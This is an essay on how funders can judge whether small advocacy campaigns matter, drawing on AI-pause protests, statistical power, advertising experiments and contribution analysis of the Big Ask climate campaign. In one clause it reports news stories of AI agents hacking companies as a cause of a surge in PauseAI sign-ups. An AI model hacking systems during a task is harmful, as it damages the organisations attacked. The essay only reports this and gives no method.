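# Measuring the impact of small-scale advocacy when outcomes are rare and counterfactual

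## What does it mean for a small campaign to make a difference?

Advocacy evaluation is the work of finding out whether a campaign changed anything. Charities, protest groups and coalitions try to change laws, companies' conduct or public opinion, and the people who fund and run them want to know whether the effort was worth it. *Refining advocacy assessment* (Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley, 2017) traces the field to the mid-1990s and notes that most of its methods come from rich democracies where campaigners can work fairly openly. Advocacy evaluators mostly can't use randomised trials, which evaluators of medicines rely on. A researcher can give a drug to half of a group of patients and withhold it from the rest, but a country has one parliament, which either passes a given law or doesn't.

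A march in London shows the problem at its usual scale. On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past several technology companies' offices in King's Cross to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause in developing more advanced systems. PauseAI (2026), one of the organisers, called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI, and complained that the British government had offered "no new legislation, not even a consultation". No pause followed, and in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports the government's reply that a ban was not the right approach.

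Suppose a funder must decide whether to pay for the next march. This is close to a real choice, because *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026) put the group's total costs at around £100,000 a year and said it had no money beyond the end of June.

### The terms, applied to one march

The march is a piece of advocacy, which *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) defines as the deliberate use of information and knowledge to change policies, practices, power relations, attitudes or actions. The definition includes only changes that improve lives. A funder should drop that condition, because it also wants to find out whether a campaign helps or harms.

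The counterfactual is what would have happened had the march not taken place. Perhaps the same journalists would have written about a pause that week and the same politicians would have signed the same letters, but nobody can observe that. Comparing the time before a campaign with the time after it can be badly misleading, as PauseAI UK's own history shows. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. A funder who had paid for a march in August would have seen sign-ups rise sharply and might have credited the march. Yet the news wasn't the only cause either, because without an organisation in place those frightened readers would have had nothing to join.

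An attribution claim is that one actor caused a stated amount of a change. A contribution claim is only that the actor was one of several causes, with no share stated. For example, in August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter in which over 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller reports both events without claiming that one caused the other. Saying that the letter won the access would be an attribution claim, while saying that it helped, along with the press coverage and the institute's own requests, would be a contribution claim and would still need evidence.

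Advocates usually prefer the weaker claim, that they were one of several causes, and with good reason. Naeve and colleagues point out that one can often verify that campaigners together put an issue on the agenda, but that it is much harder to isolate what any one group did. However, one of several causes could have contributed 60 per cent of the result or almost none of it, and those shares would justify very different grants from a funder.

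A theory of change is the written chain of steps by which a campaign is meant to reach its goal. PauseAI's appears in da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. In this theory, marches and letters show politicians that voters care about the danger. Politicians who already agree in private can then act at less political risk, and once enough governments want a pause, they sign a binding treaty. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for this to work and think PauseAI can supply three of them: a public mandate, political will in several major governments, and the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action. The other two, agreement among elites and a workable technical framework, have to come mostly from others.

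The campaigners have testimony for one link in the causal chain. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told them at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with them but needed more public support. This is some evidence that visible support matters to politicians, though a politician might also say it to end a conversation politely.

An intermediate outcome is an observable step between a campaign's actions and its goal, such as press coverage of a march or a lawmaker's signature. Its value depends on whether it leads to the later steps. For example, if press coverage doubles but ministers ignore it, the campaign is no closer to a treaty.

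The marginal effect is the change that one more unit of effort or money produces, not the average over all of it. Da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI has spent under $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries. Dividing its achievements by that sum would give an average, but the funder would be paying for future work. If a grant keeps the British group from closing, the grant's marginal effect is everything the group does from then on. If another donor would have kept the group open anyway, the grant only frees that donor's money for something else.

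### Who is campaigning, and for what

PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma set up an online chat server. It is now a federation of volunteer-based national chapters that asks for a pause in the development of advanced general-purpose AI under an international treaty. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach.

ControlAI works more through briefings to politicians. Its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. ControlAI's founder made the same case to general readers in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), which urges governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot.

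Stop the AI Race, a campaign organised by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, wants the chief executive of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing the development of frontier models, the most capable ones, if every other major lab credibly does the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes joining the campaign's San Francisco march in July because its targets "could conceivably" meet this demand.

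A demand that precise makes scoring easier, but a company's response can still be ambiguous. Sloan quotes a statement from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, that it expects the company would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Trazzi doesn't count this as a win, because a company that "expects" to pause has not committed to it. An evaluator who had not decided in advance what wording would count could record the statement as either a success or a failure.

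### Expected value

The basic quantity for the funder is an expected value:

Expected value = (change in the probability of the outcome × value of the outcome) − expected harm

The change in probability is the chance of the outcome with the march minus the chance without it, so the first term already accounts for the counterfactual. Suppose the chance of a British law to pause AI development is 2 per cent without the next march and 2.01 per cent with it, a difference of 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. Suppose also that the funder values such a law at £1 billion. That figure would be far higher for someone who thinks a pause would prevent extinction, and negative for someone who thinks it would throw away the benefits of AI. At £1 billion, the first term is 0.0001 × £1 billion = £100,000, about what PauseAI UK spends in a year.

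Expected harm is the sum of each kind of damage's probability multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent chance of £4 million of damage takes £40,000 off the march's value, leaving £60,000, so the march is no longer worth its £100,000 cost. Such harms are plausible. Anton Leicht, a writer quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, expects a popular movement to muddy the policy debate with misguided proposals and to tie serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Da Rui and Fournes themselves list ways PauseAI could do damage, including an association with violence, which they call catastrophic unless the group reacts fast. Some damage is backfire, an effect that works against the campaign's own goal. If a march makes the law less likely, that loss belongs in the first term, and subtracting it again as harm would count it twice.

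So a change of one in ten thousand can matter, but nobody can observe it. In 10,000 imagined copies of Britain, 200 pass the law without the march and 201 pass it with the march. After the march, observers in 9,799 copies see no law and conclude that marching is useless. Observers in the other 201 see the law pass, but in 200 of those it would have passed anyway. Even someone in the one copy where the march decided the matter can't tell, because nobody can rerun history without the march.

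The absence of a visible result does not show that the march failed, because its effect may have been too small to see. But an effect of one in a million would look the same, and so would a small effect in the wrong direction, so the absence of a visible result does not show that the march helped either.

Miller sketched a future in which PauseAI's protests keep doubling in size every seven months, an AI catastrophe shocks the public, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister opens negotiations for a global pause. One reader of Miller's post gave the doubling a probability of 0.5, a large enough shock 0.1, and a government response 0.1, which multiply to 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. The reader recognised that this is the probability of the whole scenario, not the difference PauseAI makes. That difference also depends on how likely such a march would be without PauseAI, and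 how far Britain could bring other countries to a treaty. If a million people would have marched without PauseAI in four out of five such futures, PauseAI's contribution falls to 0.1 per cent, before accounting for Britain's limited influence.

### Causing a law, hastening it, rewriting it

When people say a campaign "won" a law, they usually imagine a law that would never have existed without the campaign, which is the rarest and most valuable case.

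More often, a campaign probably brings forward a change that was coming anyway. One question Naeve and colleagues say an evaluator should ask is whether the advocacy made the change happen sooner. If it did, the campaign's credit is the value of the time gained, not the full value of the change. If a law does £50 million of good each year, bringing it forward by a week is worth nearly £1 million, and bringing it forward by two years is worth £100 million. Most of the value of an AI pause may depend on when it begins, because a pause is worth little if companies have already built the systems it was meant to prevent.

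A campaign can also change what a law contains. PauseAI UK has been working on amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including one that would create a route for telling the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. The government introduced the bill independently of PauseAI, so the counterfactual is the same bill without that clause. Changes to content are easier to trace than the other effects because an evaluator can compare the campaigners' draft with the final text, though someone else might have proposed the same clause.

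### What makes advocacy hard to evaluate

Many groups campaign on AI at the same time. Miller says that PauseAI and Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the present harms of AI, brought equal numbers of the 300 marchers in February. "We do not agree on everything," PauseAI's chief executive told the crowd, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered a nationwide American protest for a freeze in October. On 5 December the climate group Extinction Rebellion joined Pull the Plug for a march on Downing Street, two weeks after a separate PauseAI rally, according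 to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). If Parliament passed a pause next year, all of these campaigners could claim a share of the credit, and the shares could easily add up to several hundred percent.

Opponents may respond to a campaign that worries them by spending more, and the evaluator has to count that against the campaign. Some have a lot to spend. Transformer describes Leading the Future, a network of political funds that launched in the United States with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who don't. That sum is over 160 times what PauseAI has spent since it began. A campaign that only stops things from getting worse will also have no change to show.

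Campaigns take a long time to produce results. The British committee against the slave trade was founded in 1787, the Act banning the trade came two decades later, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. Buffardi and colleagues studied campaigns over periods of four to ten years and found substantial but unfinished progress, much of it built on work that others had done before the period began. An evaluator who looks only at the year after a march will credit the marchers with that earlier work and miss any effects that take longer to appear.

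Some campaign goals shift, and others are too open-ended to complete. The campaigns that Buffardi and colleagues examined had aims such as ending preventable deaths. PauseAI's demand is more definite, but da Rui and Fournes call the pause a means to an end and say they would back a better one if it appeared. That is sensible campaigning, but it also means that the goal can shift to match whatever the campaign achieves. Tactics and outcomes are also hard to separate. The 60 signatures, for example, are both a result of lobbying politicians and a means of pressing Google. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR), Zehra Mirza, who evaluates campaigns inside Amnesty International USA, argues against reporting only wins and losses, because an apparent loss may become a win through continued work. She has a point, but a funder who always accepts this argument can never record a failure.

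The decisions that matter happen in private. Buffardi and colleagues observe that much of advocacy consists of conversations behind closed doors, and that both sides may have reasons to overstate or understate what these achieved, so an evaluator cannot tell which way the accounts are biased. Miller reports that PauseAI UK drafted some of the speeches for a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, and that this put it in a strong position with the MPs involved. The reader who had multiplied the probabilities asked how many MPs had used the group's notes and how many had attended its film screening in Parliament; the reader recalled one or two at the screening. Only Miller and the MPs could answer, and MPs have little reason to disclose that a campaigner wrote their speeches.

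These obstacles have left a gap in the research on policy change. Naeve and colleagues searched for evaluations that measured the causal effect of advocacy by experiment or a close substitute, and found 56, none of which covered an attempt to change a policy. They all covered attempts to change how individuals or groups behave, where an evaluator can compare many people or villages.

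## Why can results alone not show whether a small campaign worked?

The obvious way to judge campaigns for new laws is to compare how many laws pass in places that had a campaign with how many pass in similar places that didn't. Some arithmetic shows how many places this comparison would need.

### How many campaigns a comparison needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Detecting an effect usually means finding a statistically significant difference, one so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. Public health researchers normally require 80 per cent power, according to *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014). A study's standard error is the typical distance between its estimate and the truth due to the luck of the sample. Power reaches 80 per cent when the true effect is 2.8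 standard errors from zero.

The figure of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that size, half of all studies would produce estimates below the threshold by chance, so power would be 50 per cent. If the true effect were 0.84 standard errors larger, only a fifth would, and power would be 80 per cent.

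For two groups of n cases each, with success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a law has a 2.0 per cent chance of passing without a campaign and a 2.1 per cent chance with one. The square bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0206 = 0.0402, the squared difference is one millionth, and 2.8² is 7.84, so n is about 315,000. The evaluator would need about 315,000 comparable campaigns and as many comparable places without one, but there are only about 200 countries. The effect assumed earlier for the next London march, an increase from 2 per cent to 2.01 per cent, is a tenth as large. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting that effect would take about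 a hundred times as many cases, or 31 million in each group.

Public opinion is easier to study than legislation because researchers can survey many people but compare only a few parliaments. Still, to detect a shift from 50 to 51 per cent support, a pollster needs about 39,000 respondents in each group, while ordinary polls have 1,000 or 1,500. A rich funder could pay for 78,000 interviews, but a march of 300 people is unlikely to shift national opinion by a full point.

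### Thirty campaigns without a success

A funder who has paid for 30 campaigns and seen no law pass can't conclude that campaigning doesn't work, because each campaign could still have had up to about a 10 per cent chance of success. This estimate comes from the statistical rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the results are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. If each campaign had a 10 per cent chance, the probability of 30 failures in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, which is just below the usual 5 per cent threshold for ruling a rate out.

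With a true success rate of 2 per cent, 30 failures in a row are more likely than not (0.98³⁰ is about 55 per cent). Yet if the campaigns caused all of those successes, and a law is worth £1 billion, each campaign was worth £20 million on average. The funder can't tell from its record whether it has that programme or a worthless one. It would take about 150 campaigns without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 2 per cent.

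One success in the 30 would not help much, because the true success rate could still be anything from about 0.1 to 17 per cent, and the law might have passed without the campaign. The rule also assumes that the campaigns are independent trials, but 30 grants to groups lobbying the same parliament for the same bill are closer to one trial than to 30.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

A statistically significant result from a small study is likely to be badly wrong, so a small study can be worse than uninformative.

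Suppose a campaign group polls 1,000 people before its campaign and another 1,000 afterwards. If support is near 50 per cent, the standard error of the change is 0.5 × √(2/1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, so only a measured shift above about 4.4 points is statistically significant. If the campaign moved opinion by half a point, the polls could show a significant shift only by luck, for instance because the second sample happened to contain more supporters. That shift would be almost nine times the true change, or more.

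Gelman and Carlin's formulas imply that the change in the two-poll example would be statistically significant about 6 per cent of the time. Those significant results would be on average more than ten times as large as the true shift, and about a quarter of them would point the wrong way, making a campaign that helped appear to have done harm. A group that ran such polls around ten separate events would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one significant rise in support, and it would cite that poll in its next grant application.

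A psychology paper on the 2012 American presidential campaign is a similar case. It reported a statistically significant difference of 17 percentage points in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. But polls showed support for Barack Obama varying by only 7 points over the entire campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had a power of 6 per cent, and a significant result would overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and have a 24 per cent chance of showing the wrong sign.

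One way to check a small study's estimate is to decide first, from outside evidence, how large an effect is plausible. Using the study's own estimate for this is circular, because only large estimates reach statistical significance in a small sample, and a large estimate makes the sample look big enough to detect the effect.

### What advertisers found with millions of customers

Advertisers face a similar problem to campaigners but have much better data. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments on which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million. The experimenters randomly assigned people to see the adverts or not, then recorded what each person bought or whether they opened an account. The median campaign reached over a million people.

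The journal version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. A confidence interval is the range of values consistent with the data, so an advertiser estimated to have broken even could have lost half its money or made a 50 per cent profit.

A profitable advert can be hard to detect in sales figures because it is cheap enough to pay off with a small rise in sales, while purchases vary enormously from person to person. In a typical retail campaign, the advertiser spent 14 cents per customer. Customers spent an average of $7 each over the period, with a standard deviation of $75, because most bought nothing and a few bought a lot. At a 50 per cent profit margin, raising sales by 35 cents per customer would earn a 25 per cent return on the advert. With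 two million people in the experiment, an analyst would very probably detect that the advert had an effect. With 200,000, the analyst would miss it 74 per cent of the time.

It was harder to show that the adverts were profitable than that they had any effect. Ten of the 25 experiments had enough power to show reliably whether the adverts had an effect, but only three could distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even. None could distinguish a 10 per cent return from breaking even, and the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to do so. Funders of campaigns also need to know the size of the effect, since almost any campaign has some effect and they have to judge whether it is large enough to justify the grant.

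Experiments have since become far more common, though many are still weak. *Close Enough?* (2022) examined 1,673 of them and found that three-quarters had at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise in the outcome, which is a lenient standard. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) compares a price change to a hammer and advertising to "a feather in a strong wind".

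Results are even harder to interpret without random assignment. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advert costs half a cent per view and each sale earns $30, so the advert pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the advertiser targets people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, comparing viewers with non-viewers produces a gap 600 times the advert's real effect. Campaigners also choose their targets. A group that briefs sympathetic MPs will find that they sign more letters than other MPs, but most of that difference may have existed before the first meeting.

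A new campaign can count the members an advert brings in more easily than a department store can count the extra sales. Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products, and a little-known group is in some ways like a new product. Hardly anyone joins it unprompted, so if an advert brings in 200 members, the increase is easy to see. But that count doesn't show how much 200 members affect the chance of a law passing.

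### The thousandth complaint

An effect that nobody can detect may still be worth paying for. Suppose a company will change a policy once it receives a thousand complaints, and nobody outside the company knows how many it has. A complaint is decisive only if exactly 999 other people complain. For someone who thinks every number of other complaints from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the probability of that is one in a thousand. If the change is worth £1 million, the complaint is worth £1,000 in expectation, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

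In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes a butcher who doesn't notice each sale but orders another 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. A shopper who buys one chicken therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, which comes to one chicken in expectation. The same holds for any threshold T, since a 1 in T chance of an effect of size T averages out to one.

The exact number of people who act matters for sharing out credit. Kagan points out that if exactly 25 people buy a chicken, each of them made the difference, because the order would not have gone out if any one of them had not bought. If 67 people buy one, no single purchase made the difference. Similarly, with a company that acts only after 1,000 complaints, each complaint was necessary if exactly 1,000 people complained, but no single complaint was necessary if 1,300 did.

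The argument depends heavily on the complainant not knowing how many others will complain. If they have good reason to expect about 200 other complaints, give or take 50, the chance of exactly 999 is practically zero. If they expect about 1,000, give or take 30, the chance is roughly 1 in 75, far higher than one in a thousand. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, builds an objection on this point. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 cheap T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. A buyer who knows these facts should put the expected effect of one purchase at essentially zero, not one extra T-shirt. Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of such slack, which absorbs one person's choice before it reaches anyone who decides how much to produce.

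Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack spaces thresholds further apart without removing them, so crossing one is less likely but has a larger effect. The T-shirt example works because the reader is told where the threshold is and how many shirts sell, and ordinary shoppers know neither about chickens. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, concede that the chance can be much less than one in T, but argue instead from market data, which suggest that a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 extra chickens. The expected effects of the single purchases must add up to that total, so they average 0.76 of a chicken each. Unless a shopper has some reason to think their own purchase is unusually ineffective, they should expect it to have about that effect.

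The replies seem right for chickens but carry over less well to campaigns. Isaacs and colleagues begin from a measured response to large changes in demand, and nobody has a comparable figure for complaints or marches. Hedden accepts that the argument would fail if producers deliberately kept their thresholds away from expected demand, but doubts that they do, since there are many producers and none controls the whole market. A company receiving complaints, however, is a single decision-maker. It knows roughly how many letters it gets in a bad month and can plan to ignore that many, much as Richard prints more shirts than he will sell.

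A funder that knows very little can start with an estimate of one in a thousand, and should adjust it as it learns more. For example, a company that has ignored ten times as many complaints as it now receives is probably not near a threshold, but a minister whose bill is three votes short may well be near one.

*Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) applies this reasoning to a union organiser choosing between two shifts. The day shift needs three organisers, and three workers will volunteer if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50 per cent chance. The night shift needs four, and the organiser has a 50 per cent chance of persuading three others to join. With the organiser's help, either shift has a 50 per cent chance of success. But the organiser makes no difference to the day shift, which will have enough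 organisers if the bill passes and too few if it doesn't, while the night shift can't succeed without the organiser. A funder comparing two AI campaigns by their chances of success would make the same mistake as an organiser who thought both shifts were equally worth joining.

### Evidence other than the final result

If counting laws can't settle whether a march was worth its cost, an evaluator can instead measure the steps that come before a law. These happen more often, and a campaign may affect them more. Suppose briefings raise the share of MPs who sign a letter from 5 to 15 per cent. By the same formula, an experiment would need about 140 MPs in each group to detect that effect, and the House of Commons has 650. The evaluator must then estimate separately how much a signature raises the chance of a law passing. Prices in forecasting markets also move long before any law passes, and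 an evaluator can use an event study to check whether they jump after a campaign acts.

Data from many similar cases can help when one campaign provides too little. For example, studies have compared protests in towns where it rained that day with protests in towns where it stayed dry. The evaluator then has to judge how similar those protests are to a march about AI.

That decision takes judgement, as does estimating how close a minister is to changing course. Experienced people may be good at this, but results will rarely show who is best. If one expert gives laws of a certain kind a 2.0 per cent chance and another gives them 2.1 per cent, it would take well over 100,000 such laws to find out which was right.

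## How does contribution analysis build a case for a campaign's part in a change?

Contribution analysis is a method for studying one campaign closely when an evaluator can't compare thousands. The evaluator writes down how the campaign was expected to cause a change, checks whether each step happened, and looks for other explanations of the result. This produces a reasoned argument about whether the campaign helped, though Befani and Mayne (2014) acknowledge in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* that it is rarely definitive proof.

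John Mayne, an evaluation practitioner, proposed contribution analysis in 1999 to make the performance figures that programmes already collected more useful to decision-makers. He later came to present it as an alternative to experiments in settings too complicated for them (Nielsen and Lemire, *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, 2026). Funders could use such an alternative because, according to *Lost Causal* (2024), few evaluations in philanthropy use robust techniques for establishing causes, and most only describe what happened.

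### Causes that only work together

The method relies on an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Suppose a short circuit starts a fire that destroys a house. The fire also needed dry timber nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. Together these three conditions were enough to burn down the house, but without the short circuit the other two would not have caused the fire. An arsonist could also have burned it down without a short circuit. Mackie called a cause like the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

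Mayne called the whole set of factors behind a change a causal package. A campaign might need a sympathetic minister, a worried public and a quiet month in Parliament before its proposal can become law. The campaign contributed if it and these other factors were together enough to produce the law, and the other factors would not have been enough without it. Befani and Mayne accept a package that was "likely sufficient", because few things in politics guarantee a result.

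A campaign can be a cause in this sense and still make no difference to the outcome. If an arsonist was waiting outside, the short circuit still caused the fire, but the house would have burned down that night anyway. Similarly, a campaign can bring about a bill that the government would otherwise have introduced for its own reasons. A funder therefore has to check separately whether another causal package would have produced the same outcome.

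### The Big Ask, step by step

The Big Ask was a campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth for a British law requiring annual cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. It began in May 2005, and 18 months later the government announced a bill, which became the Climate Change Act 2008. Carter and Childs (2018), in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, tell the campaign's history from documents and interviews. They organise it around a theory of how issues reach the political agenda, but their evidence is detailed enough to apply Mayne's six steps to it. Childs helped to run the campaign, so the account probably favours it.

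**The first step is to state the causal question.** "Did the Big Ask work?" is too broad. Kane and Levine (2018), in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, give a better model from their evaluation of MFAN, an American coalition that lobbied for a presidential directive on global development. They asked how far the coalition contributed to the directive being issued, its content, and the changes that followed. An evaluator of the Big Ask would ask separately about the announcement of a bill in autumn 2006, the content of the Act, and the later fall in emissions. Carter and Childs' evidence concerns the first two.

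**The second step is to write the theory of change.** In Friends of the Earth's simple theory, voters would press their MPs, MPs would press their party leaders, and the government would introduce the law. This assumed that ministers would not be too afraid of a public revolt, which was doubtful because protests over fuel prices had almost brought the country to a standstill in 2000. The evaluator should also list rival causes at this stage. A theory written before the result is more convincing, since anyone can draw a tidy chain of causes afterwards. In late 2004 the campaigners agreed on targets of 15,000 supporters by the end of 2007 and a strong law by 2010, and they beat both.

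**The third step is to gather the existing evidence.** The link from voters to MPs looks strong. Campaigners asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition with no legal force, and found that about 200 postcards from constituents seemed to be enough to win a signature. By May 2006, 100,000 people had sent postcards and some 300 MPs had signed. By mid-November, about 130,000 people had sent them and 412 of the 646 MPs had signed. Friends of the Earth puts the campaign's total at nearly 200,000 people, but many of them contacted their MPs after the government had agreed to a bill, to get it strengthened, so they can't have helped to cause the announcement.

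**The fourth step is to assemble the story and find its weak points.** The weak point here is the link from MPs to ministers. More than 200 MPs had signed by July 2005, yet a year later the government still had no plans for a bill. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, had rejected the idea at the launch. Her successor, David Miliband, didn't support it at first either, and in July 2006 he suggested personal carbon budgets instead. On 1 September David Cameron, the Conservative leader, shared a platform with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a bill. Within six weeks Miliband told Parliament that the government would legislate. A sceptic could reasonably say that Cameron caused the bill and the postcards made no real difference.

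**Step 5: seek more evidence.** The evaluator now concentrates on the weak link and the rival causes.

Party competition was clearly part of the causal package. Miliband reportedly said in private, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea." Cameron was using the environment to improve his party's image, and would probably have attacked Labour's record on climate change without any campaign. But he demanded a bill that Friends of the Earth had devised, rather than a carbon tax or more wind farms, and he did so after its staff had lobbied people close to him. His support was partly a result of the campaign, so an evaluator who counted it only as a rival cause would give the campaign too little credit.

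Aware that support for the bill was growing, Miliband asked his adviser for a paper on the Friends of the Earth proposal. The date of that request could show whether the campaign was influencing him without Cameron's help. Carter and Childs mention the request before they mention Cameron's endorsement, but they don't date it. The postcards would look more important if Miliband asked in August than if he asked in mid-September.

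The Stern Review, a government-commissioned report on the economic damage from climate change, is a weak rival explanation for the announcement because it came out more than two weeks later, on 30 October. Ministers may have known its conclusions in advance, so the dates don't rule it out completely. The review probably helped the bill afterwards.

Other groups have a better claim to credit for the Act, though not for the idea. When Friends of the Earth sought partners in February 2005, WWF and the bird charity RSPB decided to wait and see, and Greenpeace rejected the proposal. In March 2006, Stop Climate Chaos, a coalition of more than 100 groups, arranged for constituents to lobby 70 MPs at one event. An interviewee of the Energy Institute, a professional body, ranks the coalition's breadth as the most important reason the Act was adopted. But the coalition's biggest event, a rally of 25,000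 people in Trafalgar Square, took place after Miliband's announcement.

The participants give Friends of the Earth much of the credit. Miliband said publicly that it had played "a big role", but Befani and Mayne explain that such praise is weak evidence because someone with a reason to be generous would probably offer it whether or not the campaign had mattered. His adviser's private confirmation is stronger evidence, and many of the main participants said the same at a seminar years later.

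Similar campaigns mostly did worse. Friends of the Earth had lobbied MPs in the same way for earlier bills on home energy and road traffic, with much less success. In 2008 its sister groups in seven European countries began to campaign for climate laws, but soon ran into the financial crisis. Hungary's government withdrew a draft bill that more than 400 civil society groups supported. So the campaign could not produce a law by itself. Whether Britain would have passed one without it is harder to say, because that would require comparison with a country that had leaders like Cameron and Miliband but no campaign. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden all passed climate laws between 2011 and 2017, so Britain might well have done so eventually, though some of those countries may have been following Britain's example.

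The sixth step is to revise the story. A defensible version is that Friends of the Earth proposed a climate bill and made the idea popular enough for the opposition leader to adopt, and that competition between the parties then pushed a reluctant government to legislate. An earlier study by Carter and Michael Jacobs, a former government adviser, also treated the campaign as one factor among several. The evidence is strong that the proposal came from Friends of the Earth and fairly strong that the campaign made the law pass sooner. It is weak on whether Britain would have passed any climate law without the campaign.

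The campaign had a mixed effect on the content of the Act. The Act included two of the campaigners' demands, an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050 and coverage of aviation and shipping, but an independent advisory committee had also recommended both. Ministers refused the annual targets, which had become increasingly important to Friends of the Earth.

### What happened when evaluators tried it on American campaigns

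In a brief for the Center for Evaluation Innovation, Kane, Levine and colleagues (2017) gave the method its fullest test on advocacy by applying it to five attempts to influence state and national policy in the United States. They judged it well suited to advocacy because it requires evaluators to consider allies, opponents and policymakers together and to look for other explanations for the outcome. The drawbacks they list are that it takes time, requires diplomacy, and depends on access to both the advocates and the policymakers.

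Policymakers are hard to reach, and those who agree to talk may not be honest. Levine gives two examples in the discussion below *Using Contribution Analysis to Explore Potential Causal Linkages*, by Kane, Levine and colleagues. In one evaluation, the team could not reach the policymaker and the other witnesses contradicted each other, so the team reported no firm conclusion. In another, a policymaker said he had never heard of a children's march that was part of the campaign. The evaluators decided it wasn't in his interest to admit the march had influenced him, and relied on other sources.

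The evaluators may have been right about him, but reading interviews this way is risky. If they treat a politician's praise as confirmation that a campaign worked, and a denial only as a sign that the politician is hiding its influence, no interview can count against the campaign. The denial should have lowered their confidence at least a little.

Evaluators rarely follow Mayne's steps exactly as he set them out. Hopkins (2021), in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, draws on five advocacy evaluations and says her team never managed to carry out the steps fully or in order. When she asked an audience at a British evaluation conference whether anyone had, nobody raised a hand.

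### How far to trust the story

The people who help write a contribution story often have a stake in it. Advocates supply the theory of change and most of the early evidence, and the funder who commissions the study has already paid for the campaign. Hopkins warns that by the fifth step everyone is tired and drawn to the claims in the first draft. She suggests giving one team member the job of spotting bias at each meeting. That probably helps a little, but documents written before the result and interviews with opponents would help more. For the Big Ask, an official who had argued against the bill inside the government would be a more useful witness than another campaigner.

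Evaluators also choose which rival causes to test, and Hopkins says there is rarely enough money to examine more than a handful in depth. The evaluator Rick Davies raised a related problem with Kane and colleagues. A programme with six outputs and six outcomes has 36 possible causal links, and since each may be present or absent, there are 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion. Levine replied that she and her colleagues treat a campaign's briefings, meetings and events as one package, and ask only whether the package contributed. This answers Davies if a funder wants to know whether the campaign as a whole mattered, but it doesn't help an organiser choose between another march and another round of briefings.

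There is no agreed standard yet for how many rival explanations an evaluation must consider or how strong its evidence must be. Nielsen and Lemire propose a draft standard and cite a fellow evaluator who suspects that some studies are contribution analysis only in name. The World Bank's 2026 *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges uncertainty about which kinds of claims the method can support.

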